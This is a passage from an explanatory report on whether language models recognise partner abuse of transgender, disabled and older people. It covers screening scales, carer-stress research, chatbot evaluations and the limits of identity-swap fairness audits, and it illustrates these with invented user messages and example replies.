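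*Development of a Novel Tool to Assess Intimate Partner Violence* (2019) introduced four questions to fill the gap. Peitzmeier, Wirtz and colleagues (2021), in *The transgender-specific intimate partner violence scale for research and practice*, then developed a scale of eight yes-or-no questions. As listed on EMERGE's *Transgender-Specific Intimate Partner Violence (T-IPV) Scale*, they cover:

- hiding or destroying hormones, clothing or other items
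- pressure to give up parts of transition
- pressure to dress or look like the wrong gender
- outing, or threatening it
- saying that nobody else would want a transgender partner
- saying that the victim is not a "real" man or woman
- using the wrong name or pronoun in order to hurt
- telling the victim not to "act" trans, or to be more feminine or masculine

To validate the scale, the researchers first gave it to 661 transgender women and other transfeminine people (assigned male at birth and identifying with femininity) in the eastern and southern United States. Factor analysis showed that answers to different questions tended to go together as if they had one underlying cause, and this pattern fitted moderately to well in a separate online sample of 481. The scale's internal consistency was 0.83 out of a maximum of 1. Nearly half the respondents (48.7%) answered "yes" at least once. People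 who reported these acts were also more likely to report other kinds of violence, as expected if the scale measures abuse, and post-traumatic stress disorder was 1.5 times as common among them.

The validation included no transgender men, so it can't show how well the question about hidden items works for binders, which transgender women don't use. None of the eight questions covers documents, immigration or custody. A single "yes" counts as abuse. The 2019 version counted the remark that nobody else would want the victim only when a partner used it to pressure them to stay. The newer question counts the remark alone, even if the partner said it once in a quarrel and apologised. That may be acceptable in a survey, but a chatbot that treated each item as proof of abuse would raise too many false alarms.

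### Missing testosterone

This invented message has three plausible innocent readings: "I'm a trans man, eight months on testosterone gel. My wife says she's grieving the woman she married, and I get that. But the gel's gone missing three times now, so I keep skipping doses. When we argue she goes back to my old name. She says she'll look after the gel from now on so I stop losing it. Is it bad for me to keep stopping and starting?"

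A model could answer this as a medical question, explaining what missed doses do, recommending a phone reminder and perhaps praising the wife's offer. If she has been taking the gel away, that advice would give her control of it.

A model could also focus on her grief, telling him that partners need time to adjust and suggesting couples counselling. This may be good advice, since a spouse's transition can be a real loss, but her grief doesn't explain where the gel went. Like many of the abused men in earlier sections, he made an excuse for her before anyone asked.

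The third possibility is to treat the message as a disagreement about transition and propose that he slow down until they are both comfortable. She is entitled to her own feelings about staying married to a man, but this compromise would give her a say in whether he gets his medicine, which she shouldn't have.

None of these details proves abuse, because people lose things and use old names by mistake. The most useful fact to add would be where the gel turned up. Finding it at the back of her wardrobe would suggest that she hid it, while finding it in his own gym bag would suggest that he forgot it was there. It would also help to know whether the gel goes missing after he does something she dislikes, such as seeing transgender friends.

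Her use of his old name is ambiguous too. After ten years of saying it, she may well slip when she is upset and then correct herself. But if she uses his right name everywhere except in arguments, and keeps using the old one until he gives in, she is punishing him.

A woman struggling with her partner's transition to male might cry, see a counsellor, or say that she isn't attracted to men and may leave. All of that could hurt him badly without being abusive. It would be abusive to withhold his testosterone gel until he stopped going out, or to threaten to tell his boss that he is trans if he left. Her grief might be sincere in either case, so the model should find out what happens when he says no to her rather than try to decide whether she is really grieving.

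*The Gender Non-affirmation from Sexual Partners Scale* similarly measures partners' failure to affirm someone's gender separately from partner violence. Its questions about violence include one about a partner hiding someone's hormones.

A good reply would answer the medical question briefly and refer him to whoever prescribes the gel, who may be able to replace it. It would then say that three disappearances are worth taking seriously, ask where the gel was each time, and suggest that he keep it himself for now. It shouldn't yet tell him that his wife is abusing him. If his answers point to control, the model also needs to ask about danger, and the standard questions may not be enough. In *Risks of Severe Assault and Intimate Partner Homicide*, 13 transgender survivors described some warning signs known from research on cisgender women and several specific to transgender people. Any service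 the model suggests has to accept transgender men.

A model can also be too quick to blame the spouse. A model trained to support transgender users might treat every doubt a wife expresses as transphobia, and encourage a transgender man to leave a wife who is sad but kind. Transgender people can also be abusive, for example by calling a partner transphobic whenever she refuses sex. Asking what happens after a refusal would also help reveal this abuse.

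### How models answer transgender users

No published study appears to test whether language models recognise partner abuse when the victim is transgender. Prama and colleagues' audit labelled people only as women or men, and changing the pronouns in its stories would not have added the tactics described here. Existing research examines how models discuss transgender people or answer their questions on other subjects.

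The closest evidence on tone comes from Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025), in *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*. They gave two popular models real questions about transgender identity from the question-and-answer website Quora, and interpreted the replies using their own knowledge of the transgender community. The replies were pro-trans, but Hobbs and colleagues, whose team includes Scheuerman, summarise the study as showing that models can seem affirming while perpetuating subtler forms of transphobia. The study was a close reading by experts, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

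An affirming reply to the man with the missing gel might use the right pronouns, congratulate him on eight months of testosterone and then explain his wife's behaviour as a natural response to his transition. This would treat his being transgender as the cause of the trouble and leave her conduct unexamined. The reply would still score well on a test that measured only politeness or respect for his identity.

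Models also tend to bring up identity when the subject is something else. *Unequal Voices* found that texts generated about queer people mentioned pronouns and misgendering more often than texts about others, and that a disproportionate number put identity first in every context tested. The researchers connect this with "trans broken arm syndrome", in which a doctor attributes a transgender patient's unrelated problem to being transgender. In a conversation about abuse, a model that does this might discuss the old name at length and overlook the gel.

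In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, 38 prompts, most of them in pairs with and without a mention of an LGBTQIA+ identity. Medically trained reviewers judged 43% to 62% of replies inappropriate when the prompt mentioned such an identity, and 47% to 65% when it didn't. Inappropriate replies were therefore no more common when the prompt mentioned an identity, but the reviewers saw more severe bias in replies to those prompts. The models are now old, and none of the listed prompts concerned an abusive partner.

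The same paper describes a larger study of emergency-department cases, in which models recommended mental health care for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically appropriate. A similar tendency could harm people who are being abused. If a man can't sleep because his wife has threatened to out him, a model might suggest that he see a therapist about his anxiety and not address the threat.

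There is just as little research on actual users. Shekarchi and colleagues found only 12 studies with direct evidence from young LGBTQ+ people on chatbots or virtual reality. In one, 15 American teenagers found shortcomings in the transgender-specific content of Roo, a sexual health chatbot run by Planned Parenthood. Planned Parenthood then made some of the changes the teenagers had helped to design. In Hobbs and colleagues' survey, the 21 transgender respondents felt much less positive about chatbots than the other respondents did. People who distrust chatbots may never describe an abusive relationship to one, so logs of real conversations would leave them out.

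Developers could test recognition directly by keeping the victim transgender and changing only what the partner does. In one version of the message, the gel turns up in the man's gym bag. In another, his wife returns it after he cancels a weekend with friends. Before the test, specialists in abuse of transgender people would label the versions. A model would miss the abuse if it gave both men the same advice about missed doses, and would raise a false alarm if it accused both wives.

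## When the abusive partner is also the carer: disability and late life

A partner-carer is a partner who also provides the care that a disabled or ill person depends on. They may keep the person's medicine, do the shopping, hold the bank card and push the wheelchair. This makes it easy to commit abuse, such as hiding the medicine. The abuse is hard to recognise because much of it resembles care.

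### Control through care

Many disabled people need help with basic tasks. In *Profiling abuse and neglect of women with disabilities*, an analysis of American data, 56.9% of the women needed personal assistance. Among those with cerebral palsy, 42.4% needed help preparing meals and 18.2% needed help using the toilet. An abusive partner can punish a woman by delaying this kind of help, without doing anything that looks like an assault, for example by leaving her in a wet bed for an hour after an argument.

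Dewis Choice, a project at Aberystwyth University in Wales, supports and studies people aged 60 or over whose partners or relatives abuse them. *Transforming the response to domestic abuse in later life* (Wydall, Freeman and Zerk, 2020), the project's guidance for professionals, describes carers who withhold walking aids, glasses and hearing aids, open the post and make visitors uncomfortable. Someone who speaks through a tablet computer cannot speak or ask a chatbot for help if their partner takes it away.

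An abuser can harm someone by giving them too little medicine or too much. Withholding insulin can kill. Extra sedatives make a person drowsy and confused, which makes them less likely to be believed if they complain.

Disability benefits give an abusive carer a reason to make the person they care for seem as helpless as possible. Some of Dewis Choice's clients said that relatives had coerced them into pretending they couldn't do routine tasks during official assessments. They felt ashamed, and were left with a record that understated what they could do, which would make it harder to argue later that they could manage alone.

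The threat to put someone in a care home works because it may be realistic. A woman who can't get out of bed without her husband may have nowhere else to go at short notice, so a chatbot could be wrong to call the threat empty.

Some control looks like kindness. *Domestic abuse and the co-existence of dementia* (Wydall, Freeman and Zerk, 2022), a later Dewis Choice toolkit, describes abusers who do everything for a person instead of helping them do it themselves, and refuse equipment that would make the person more independent. A wife who buttons her husband's shirt every morning may only be in a hurry. It is more worrying if she has also turned down a stairlift and tells his friends he is too ill for visitors.

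### Prevalence and screening

Figures for particular disabilities are patchy. The review *Contemporary Treatment of Crime Victims/Survivors* collects these:

| Group | Reported abuse |
|---|---|
| People with physical disabilities | 38% physical abuse, 23% economic abuse |
| People with learning disabilities | 19% domestic abuse in the previous year |
| Women with hearing impairments | Over 70% psychological abuse |
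| People with visual impairments | About 8% domestic abuse |
| People with schizophrenia | 73% domestic abuse |
| Autistic adults | Nearly twice the risk of other adults |

The studies behind these rows counted different things, so the rows can't be used to rank the disabilities by risk. The schizophrenia figure comes from a sample of 79. According to the review, disabled women are also 30% more likely than other women to experience domestic abuse, a much smaller difference than in the official figures for England and Wales, where their rate is double. People whose carers answer the phone for them are also hard to reach in any survey.

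Standard screening questions cover hitting, threats and insults, so they miss harm done by withholding help. In 2001, the American researcher Margaret Nosek and colleagues asked women with disabilities open-ended questions about abuse and used the answers to build the Abuse Assessment Screen–Disability (AAS-D). According to *A scoping review of measurement of violence against women and disability*, it adds two questions to the standard screen. One is about being kept from using a wheelchair, respirator or other assistive device. The other is about being refused help with an essential need, such as taking medicine, using the toilet, getting out of bed, dressing, eating or drinking.

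E-HITS, the questionnaire from the last section, would miss a woman whose husband leaves her in bed until noon but never hits or verbally abuses her. She would answer "yes" to the second of the questions added in the AAS-D. Neither added question covers sedation, misuse of her benefits or threats to put her in a care home. A "yes" also doesn't always indicate abuse, since a husband with a bad back may refuse to lift his wife. Nosek's team designed the screen for women, but a chatbot could ask a man the same questions.

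More sensitive screening also tends to flag more people who have not been abused. The National Institute of Justice's *Elder Abuse Workshop* (2008) describes a questionnaire that researchers in Florida tested on 26 older people with confirmed abuse or neglect and 69 with no known abuse. It flagged 20 of the 26, a sensitivity of 77%, but also 24 of the 69. The workshop's record gives a specificity (the share of unabused people a test correctly clears) of 42%, though these counts imply 65%.

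Suppose a chatbot with the accuracy those counts suggest assessed 1,000 older people, one in six of whom were being abused. *Contextual Factors Associated with Abuse of Home-Dwelling Persons with Dementia* (Steinsheim, Malmedal and colleagues, 2023) gives that as the yearly rate for older people living at home. The chatbot would flag about 128 of the 167 victims and about 290 of the other 833 people, so roughly seven in ten of its warnings would be wrong. A flag like this is therefore a good reason to ask another question, but not to accuse anyone.

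The workshop also covered a survey of 903 older people. Those who could answer privately on a computer seemed more willing to report psychological and financial abuse than those who had to answer an interviewer. Some older victims may likewise tell a chatbot things they would not tell a doctor.

### Old abuse, new abuse and illness

Abuse in late life has often gone on for decades. *Domestic Abuse in Later Life* (Brandl and Cook-Daniels, 2002) reviews 54 North American studies, including one based on a 1985 national survey of couples. In that survey, 5.8% of couples aged 60 or over and 18.2% of younger couples had experienced physical violence in the past year. Only 49 older couples had experienced it, and in 40% of these the violence had begun at least 25 years earlier. *Abuse in Later Life* (Brandl and Davis, 2016) calls such long-running abuse "domestic violence grown old".

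Someone who has lived with abuse for fifty years may not mention it to a chatbot because it isn't new. She may ask only about the latest change, such as having her husband at home all day. Wydall and colleagues found that abuse can escalate when the abuser retires, or when either partner's health fails and the abuser fears losing control. Some of their clients had new partners who became abusive soon after the couple moved in together.

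Illness can also bring violence into a peaceful marriage. In *Violence against older women*, a review of interview studies, one woman said her husband of 47 years had never hit her before and now seemed like another person. Women in this situation took comfort in a diagnosis of dementia and grieved for the man they had known. Women whose husbands had always been violent saw the violence after the diagnosis as a continuation of the earlier abuse.

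A chatbot could therefore ask a carer, "Was he ever like this before he became ill?" The answer affects what the violence means and what she may want to do about it. It doesn't show how much danger she is in, because a man who doesn't know what he is doing can still injure her badly.

People tend to underestimate frail abusers. Solace's *Older survivors* (2022), guidance from a London charity for abused women, lists as a myth the belief that frail people can't abuse anyone. Washing or dressing a violent partner brings the carer within reach. Wydall and colleagues describe carers whose partners kicked them, gripped them or hit them with walking sticks. When they were younger, some of these carers had left the house until the danger passed, but now none of them could because their partners needed them there. Medical Xpress (2020) quotes a carer whose partner, a woman with dementia, threatened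 the carer with scissors while demanding medicine she had already taken.

Brandl and Cook-Daniels cite a study of 93 women caring for a husband or another older relative, in which 29% had been abused by the person they cared for. Wives reported significantly more abuse than daughters did. Some of these women never tell anyone. According to Wydall and colleagues, carers may play down a partner's violence because they fear that professionals will decide they can't cope and move the partner into a care home.

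*Characteristics of domestic violence perpetrators with dementia from police records*, which used records from New South Wales, Australia, concludes that incidents involving suspects with dementia are potentially fatal and mainly affect spouses, however frail the suspects seem. In *Older Perpetrators of Domestic Violence*, Reutens, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025) analysed a larger set of records, covering 10,708 incidents with suspects aged 55 or over. Physical abuse made up a larger share of the abuse by women over 65 than of the abuse by men or by women aged 55 to 64. This is a reason not to dismiss an old man who says his wife hits him, though it doesn't show that older women are more violent than men, because the figure is a share of the incidents that police attended.

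The dispute over whether women and men are equally abusive reappears here. Brandl and Cook-Daniels describe a random survey of 2,020 older people in Boston that found 23 abusive wives and 14 abusive husbands. But only 6% of the men abused by their wives had been injured, compared with 57% of the women abused by their husbands.

### When the victim has dementia

In about a fifth of Dewis Choice's 131 cases, the victim, the abuser or both had dementia. When the victim has dementia, it is a second possible cause of signs of abuse. Wydall and colleagues list bruises, weight loss, isolation, low mood and loss of independence among the effects of abuse that people wrongly attribute to dementia. Abusers encourage this mistake by blaming bruises on poor balance, or by taking money and saying that the victim has forgotten where it went.

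A chatbot that knows about the dementia can still ask questions that help to separate the two explanations:

| What the user says | Possible effect of dementia | Possible abuse | Useful question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Money keeps vanishing from my purse" | The user spent or hid it and forgot | A partner takes it | Who else uses your purse or bank card? |
| "I never see anyone now" | Conversation has become tiring | A partner turns visitors away | What happens when a friend offers to visit? |
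| "I'm covered in bruises" | The user falls more often | A partner handles the user roughly | Where are the bruises, and who helps you wash? |
| "He says I've had my tablets" | The user forgot taking them | A partner withholds them | Could a pharmacist or nurse check the packet? |

Help from other people may matter more than the user's answers. Rosemary, one of Dewis Choice's clients, was 86 and had dementia, and her husband had abused her throughout their 62-year marriage. She used to hide in the bedroom when she noticed that he was about to become violent. She lost that skill to dementia and forgot that confronting him led to worse injuries. She sometimes fled the house in unsafe ways, such as climbing through the bathroom window. A domestic abuse organisation had said it lacked the training to help someone with dementia.

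Rosemary's husband was particularly angry when she burned his food or forgot her medicine. If she had asked a chatbot how to stop burning dinner, it could sensibly have suggested a kitchen timer. But the conversation would not have revealed the violence unless the chatbot also prompted her to describe what happened when dinner burned. Rosemary wanted to stay in her home with her husband. Dewis Choice and her social worker arranged for paid carers to provide meals and medicine every day, and her relatives, neighbours and hairdresser kept watch through a WhatsApp group.

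Dementia can also lead victims who once hid the abuse to talk about it openly as they lose their inhibitions, according to The Conversation's *The combination of dementia and domestic abuse is all too often overlooked*. Wydall and colleagues found that some abusers knew this and responded by speaking for the victim or claiming that nobody else could understand them. Details that change between tellings don't prove that a story is false, but some people with dementia sincerely accuse relatives of thefts that never happened. Solace recommends considering what is usual for the individual, which is difficult for a chatbot with no prior knowledge of them.

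Surveys are little help because many leave these victims out. In one national US study described at the 2008 workshop, interviewers ended the conversation if they had even the slightest concern that the person had dementia. For people with serious cognitive impairment, the researchers planned to question carers instead, but some of those carers could have been the abusers.

Abuse can cause memory loss. *Thirty Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease Unified by a Common Neuroimmune–Neuroinflammation Mechanism* cites the case of a 76-year-old woman with dementia whose relatives said that her husband had abused her for years. An examination of her brain after death suggested that head injuries had contributed to the dementia. A single case can't show how often this happens, but a diagnosis of dementia is no reason to stop asking about violence.

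Professionals often don't ask older people about abuse. Solace cites Dewis Choice's finding that professionals lacked "professional curiosity" about abuse among people over 60. *Learning from Domestic Homicide Reviews/Safeguarding Adults Reviews*, a briefing by Kirklees Council in England on the case of "Mrs McKenzie", uses the same phrase as a heading and has another heading on dementia and cognitive decline.

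### Does stress make carers abusive?

According to the carer-stress theory, carers become abusive because the work exhausts them. They lose patience and start to shout, handle the person roughly or neglect them. If exhaustion is the main cause, abuse should be more common when the person needs more care, and giving the carer relief should reduce it.

Early tests counted against the theory that carer stress causes elder abuse. Pillemer and Finkelhor (1989), in *Causes of elder abuse*, compared abused older people with a control group and found much more support for the carer's personality problems as an explanation than for stress. According to Brandl and Cook-Daniels's summary, the 46 victims' abusers were more likely than the relatives of 215 controls to have a history of arrest, psychiatric hospital treatment or other violence. They also depended more on the older person for money and housing,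 whereas under the stress theory the victim should be the dependent one.

A Canadian study in the same review shows how research can overstate the role of stress in abuse. Reis and Nahmiash compared 44 abusive carers who were clients of a support agency with 46 non-abusive clients and 46 non-abusive carers who weren't clients. Stress was associated with being a client, but it didn't distinguish abusive clients from non-abusive ones. If the researchers had compared the abusive clients only with carers outside the agency, they would probably have blamed stress for the abuse. The abusive carers were more depressed and had less support from other people, and stress was indirectly linked to abuse through depression.

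Bonnie Brandl, an American specialist in abuse in later life, is one of the theory's best-known critics. Brandl and Davis call it a "common misconception" that carer stress is a root cause of abuse, and argue that most abusers feel entitled to control the victim. *Policy Implications of Recognizing that Caregiver Stress is Not the Primary Cause* (2013) warns that blaming stress hampers efforts to end the abuse. A doctor who thinks a husband hits his wife because he is tired may arrange a weekend off for him and never ask her whether she feels safe when he returns.

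But entitlement doesn't explain everything either. Yan (2019), in *Elder Abuse by Family Caregiver*, surveyed 693 carers, of whom 52.7% admitted to psychological aggression, 11% to physical assault and 1.3% to causing an injury. The rates did not differ significantly between carers of people with dementia and other carers. It seems unlikely that more than half of these carers were systematically controlling the person they looked after, and many had probably shouted at someone who kept them awake.

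The burden of care does seem to affect the risk of abuse for some people. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Caregiver Neurotic Personality Trait and Elder Abuse*, followed 800 Chinese carers of people with dementia for two years. Anxious, moody carers were more likely to become abusive, but this depended on whether their burden changed. A light or easing burden appeared to protect against abuse. Gimeno, Val and Cardoso Moreno (2021), in *Relation among Caregivers' Burden, Abuse and Behavioural Disorder in People with Dementia*, found that difficult behaviour by the person with dementia was correlated with both a heavier burden and more abuse, though rough treatment could itself make someone more agitated.

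Much of this evidence groups partners with adult children, whose motives may differ. A son who has moved back in because he can't pay rent is in a different position from a wife of fifty years.

On balance, Brandl is right that stress is a poor general explanation of abuse, though it probably does cause some outbursts and some neglect. Stress is least convincing as an explanation for planned behaviour, such as intercepting letters or rehearsing a victim for a benefits assessment. A carer can also be both exhausted and controlling, so proof of exhaustion doesn't rule out abuse. Wydall and colleagues accept that some carers are genuinely stressed and that a break may resolve the stress. But they tell professionals never to presume that harm is unintentional, partly because their earlier research found cases where unintentional abuse became intentional over time.

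### What chatbot tests cover

No published study appears to test whether language models recognise partner abuse of disabled or older people.

The nearest test on disability is *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), by a team at Microsoft. The team gave 175 prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 3 and Phi-4, and evaluators with experience of disability judged 23.6% of the replies harmful, after a fifth evaluator settled disagreements. Even ordinary questions with no hostile intent drew harmful replies 13.9% of the time. The test covers twelve kinds of harm, including dangerous advice, stereotyping and pity, but not abuse by a partner or carer.

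Disabled people who helped to design the test reported that models reasoned in more discriminatory ways when a third party, such as an employer, asked the question than when the disabled person did. This could matter here because a carer is also a third party. But Kim and colleagues did not compare carers' messages with those of the people they care for, so we can only guess whether the pattern extends to couples.

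Tests of how models advise carers can overlook a different problem, abuse by the carer. In *InvisibleBench*, Madad (2025) had four models talk to simulated carers in 17 scenarios. The models detected between 11.8% and 44.8% of crises, which included carers' veiled hints that they couldn't go on. A model that caught every such hint might protect the carer and still miss that the carer was hurting someone. Madad works for GiveCare, a company in this field, and the models tested are now old.

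Madad also cites research in which models gave people who presented themselves as patients or carers 17% more supportive language than they gave practitioners, but 19% less specific knowledge. That would be a bad combination for a carer who needs to hear that locking someone in a bedroom is dangerous. Two newer studies, *RubRIX* (2026) and *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026), also evaluate answers to carers' questions. Tests like these begin with the carer's account, so they include the other person only as the carer describes them.

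### One household, two messages

Suppose a man writes: "My wife's looked after me since my stroke and I know I'm hard work. I need my frame to get to the toilet but she keeps it in the hall at night in case I fall. I rang my brother on Sunday and now she's put the phone away again, so I'm on the old laptop. She says I've had my tablets when I'm sure I haven't. If I argue she says she'll have to look at homes. My memory's not great. How can I be less of a burden?"

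His wife writes to a chatbot the same evening: "I've looked after my husband since his stroke and I'm shattered. He'd fall if he got up in the night, so I keep his frame in the hall. He rang his brother on Sunday and got himself in a state, so I've put the phone away. He argues about tablets he's already had! I've told him that if this goes on I'll have to look at homes. Nobody ever thanks me. How do I stop feeling so guilty?"

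The obvious reply to her would address burnout, reassuring her that guilt is normal, that she is doing an amazing job, and that she is allowed to set boundaries. If she is controlling him, this reply would justify taking his phone as a boundary and ease the guilt that might have made her give it back.

The obvious reply to him would focus on memory and suggest a pill organiser, a check-up, letting his wife take charge of the tablets, and perhaps a thank-you note. Each suggestion could be reasonable on its own, but together they would teach him to trust her account over his own and give her more control over his medicine.

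Professionals make a similar mistake when they assume that relatives who provide care have good intentions, an assumption Wydall and colleagues call the "rule of optimism". Models might also take a gentler tone with this wife, as they did with women in GAMA-Bench's confessions. A husband who put his wife's phone away might arouse suspicion sooner.

The two messages describe nearly the same events. They differ on whether he has had his tablets and on why she acts as she does. A model doesn't have to resolve either point to recognise that a man who has had a stroke can't reach the toilet or call for help at night. That needs to change this evening, whether his wife is cruel or frightened that he will break a hip.

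All of it has a believable innocent explanation. He may have fallen twice last month. If the stroke damaged his memory, a second dose of some medicines could be dangerous. His brother may shout at him. She may mention care homes because she can't carry on, and she has a right to stop being his carer.

To learn how these rules work, the model could ask her what he does when he needs the toilet at night and when he gets the phone back. "He rings a bell and I get up" suggests a carer managing a risk, while "he should have gone before bed" suggests neglect at best. If she returns the phone once he has calmed down, she may be clumsily trying to protect him, but if she waits for him to apologise, she is using it to control him.

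The model could also ask whether she would let someone else help. An exhausted carer will often welcome help, and an abuser may refuse it because a visitor might notice the abuse. But a refusal proves little, since she may be unable to pay or afraid that a visitor will report her for not coping. The model should also ask whether her husband has ever hurt or frightened her, a question carers seldom hear.

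A good reply to her would acknowledge that she is worn out, then say plainly that he needs his phone and a way to reach the toilet tonight. It could suggest a commode or urine bottle by the bed, a bell, and a record of each dose that they can both check. It should encourage her to ask for a break before she reaches the point of hurting him. It shouldn't tell her that she has nothing to feel guilty about, though it needn't call her an abuser.

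The reply to him should first ask whether he is safe and whether his wife can read what is on the laptop. It should tell him not to take extra tablets until a pharmacist or nurse has checked. Then it can say that his need for care doesn't give anyone the right to cut him off from his brother or to end arguments by threatening to put him in a care home. It can also ask whom he could tell. His wife's message confirms that he is right about the phone despite his poor memory, but a chatbot with only his message wouldn't know that.

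Suspicion would do real damage if the innocent explanation is true. In *Family caregiver mistreatment of the elderly*, a study of 829 carers and the relatives they looked after in Barcelona, 86.6% of the pairs had got on well before the relative needed care. The carers were 63 years old on average, and 82.8% were women. If a chatbot told a tired woman of that age that she was abusing her husband, she might stop asking for help, which would leave him without his walking frame and her still getting up to him alone.

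## What swapping identities cannot test

Every swap audit assumes that a story means the same thing after the swap. Often it does, but some swaps change the meaning. If an audit replaced the stroke survivor in the last section with a healthy man of 30, his wife could keep a walking frame in the hall every night without trapping him, because he would not need it to walk.

The assumption comes from research on fairness in machine learning. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) quotes a definition under which a decision about a person is fair if it would be the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. Applying it means supposing that nothing else about the person changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the idea into a test for programs that flag toxic comments:

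|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ ε

Here *f*(*x*) is the program's score for a comment, *f*(*x′*) is its score for the same comment with the identity words swapped, and ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. Garg and colleagues warned that a good program should fail this test on some pairs. People often use "That's so gay" as an insult but rarely use "That's so straight" as one, so the two comments should get different scores.

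Prama and colleagues made the same assumption when they attributed differences between their four versions of each post to gender rather than to the story. The assumption is reasonable for a post about a confiscated bank card, but not for one about a threat to reveal that someone is gay.

### The same words, a different story

In an invented example, a man writes, "My boyfriend says if I move out he'll tell everyone at work about us." The threat works because the man's colleagues don't know he is gay. If "boyfriend" becomes "girlfriend", his colleagues would learn only that he has a girlfriend. A model that interpreted both messages correctly would identify coercion in the original and merely something odd in the new version, and a swap audit would count this difference as bias. The same audit would pass a model that missed the coercion and answered both messages with tips on communication.

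Changing the writer's age would also affect how serious a threat of outing is. *Don't You Love Me?* suggests that the fear of being outed may give abusers more power over older people who have hidden their identity for many years. The partner's sex is only a rough guide to whether outing is a threat, since a bisexual man's girlfriend can threaten to out him too.

Swapping the sexes can change how dangerous an attack is, especially if the story doesn't give anyone's size. In *Sex Differences in Intimate Partner Violence Lethality Risk Screening Administration and Outcomes*, women were about five times as likely as men to report strangulation. In the Australian survey by Mathews and colleagues, 10.1% of women and 7.5% of men said a partner had harmed or threatened them with a weapon, a much narrower gap than for choking. A model therefore has less reason to judge the danger differently after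 a swap when the attacker is holding a knife than when the attacker is choking the victim.

Age also changes the likely causes of confusion. Suppose someone writes, "Since my partner took over my tablets I've been muddled and I keep falling." In a 30-year-old, these symptoms are unusual enough to suggest the tablets straight away, but an 80-year-old could have them for many other reasons. *Psychotropic drug-induced adverse drug reactions in 462,661 psychiatric inpatients* notes that bad reactions to medicines in older people often appear as falls, delirium or mental decline, which makes them harder to trace to a drug. A model could reasonably suspect the tablets more in the younger person, but it should ask both users what they are taking and who gives it to them, and tell both to have a pharmacist or doctor check their medicines.

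Before an audit begins, human readers can check whether swapping identities has changed a text's meaning. For *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), three of the researchers rated altered versions of texts that had originally referred to Islam. All 200 versions made by substituting words kept the original label. 84% passed every check when the minimum score for similarity of meaning was 3, but none did when it was 4, so a text can keep its label while its meaning shifts. The raters added that they were all white citizens of Western countries, which could have affected which substitutions they considered neutral. Someone checking stories of abuse would need to know why a threat works to notice that a swap had made it ineffective.

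### What a model should do in each case

A model should sometimes give the same answer after a swap and sometimes a different one, depending on the detail.

| Detail in the story | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Identity makes no difference | A partner keeps the victim's bank card | Give the same answer whoever the victim is |
| Identity changes the risk | A much stronger partner attacks with bare hands | Recognise the abuse in every version, but adjust the estimate of danger |
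| The tactic works only on some people | A partner threatens to out the victim | Recognise the threat where it has force, and don't invent one where it has none |

A swap audit works well for the bank card. For the bare-handed attack, it can still test whether the model recognises abuse, but a difference in danger ratings isn't necessarily a mistake. *An Updated and Revised Dyadic Model of Partner Violence* finds that the known risk markers mostly apply to both sexes but differ in strength between them. Alcohol use, for instance, is more strongly associated with committing partner violence among men than among women. A model's questions should therefore cover drinking whether the abuser is a man or a woman, even if the answer carries somewhat different weight. A swap provides no useful comparison for the threat of outing.

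Chang and colleagues made similar distinctions in their test of medical advice for LGBTQIA+ patients. Before they ran any model, they sorted the prompts by whether identity should affect care. A gay man with a cough and a runny nose should get the same list of possible diagnoses as any other man. Identity does matter for an asexual patient with low libido, who may need no treatment. Some questions, such as a trans man's question about whether testosterone would make him infertile, had no counterpart, so the researchers left them unpaired.

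Models have trouble telling when identity matters, and the usual fairness tests don't reveal it. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating every group alike. They then wrote questions for which the right answer is sometimes to treat groups differently. One describes a shop that bans headwear for its staff and asks which item it might forbid a job interviewee to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on two older benchmarks, but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising real differences. Prompts that encouraged them to notice differences also led them to treat groups differently when they shouldn't.

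Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether group differences mattered to a question and then answer it. This approach scored best at recognising such differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But correcting a model's first decision did not always improve its final answer.

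Neither study covered partner abuse, but a developer who responded to poor results in a swap audit by telling a model to ignore identity could easily make it worse at recognising outing threats. Garg and colleagues tried an extreme version of this, replacing every identity word with the same placeholder. Their program then passed the swap test automatically, but it could no longer tell the insult from the harmless phrase.

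### What a clean result leaves out

Researchers can avoid these problems by using only stories that still make sense when the identities are swapped, as Si and colleagues did for GAMA-Bench. This was the right choice for testing whether models judge the same conduct equally, but it means that a perfect score on GAMA-Bench would not show whether a model can recognise abuse that exploits someone's identity.

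Suppose 100 abused gay men write to a chatbot. In 75 of the messages, the abuse could be used against a victim of any sexuality, and the model detects it 80% of the time, the same rate as for straight couples. In the other 25, the abuse depends on the victim being gay, and the model detects it only 40% of the time. An audit that swaps identities would use only the 75 messages and find no gap. But the model would miss the abuse of 30 of the 100 gay men, compared with 20 of every 100 straight victims if all their stories could be swapped.

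Those figures are invented, but general questionnaires given to people miss cases in a similar way. In *Abuse Assessment Screen–Disability (AAS-D)*, McFarlane, Hughes and colleagues (2001) tried the screen described in the last section on 511 women with physical disabilities. Its two standard questions identified 40 women as abused in the past year, and the two questions added for disabled women identified another 10. Of the first 40, 24 named a partner as the abuser, as did three of the other 10. The standard questions therefore missed about one in nine victims of partner abuse.

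*The IPV-GBM Scale* (Stephenson and Finneran, 2013), a survey of 912 gay and bisexual men in Atlanta, suggests a much larger blind spot, though its results are harder to interpret. A short form of the Conflict Tactics Scales counted 28.2% of the men as victims in the past year, while a new scale based on focus groups with gay and bisexual men counted 45.8%. The older scale missed 41.7% of the men the new one identified. But the researchers acknowledge that many of the added questions concern things that happen in straight couples too, such as reading a partner's texts. The most common experience was having a partner criticise one's clothes, which only about a fifth of the men considered violent. The new scale may therefore have counted some men as victims who were not abused.

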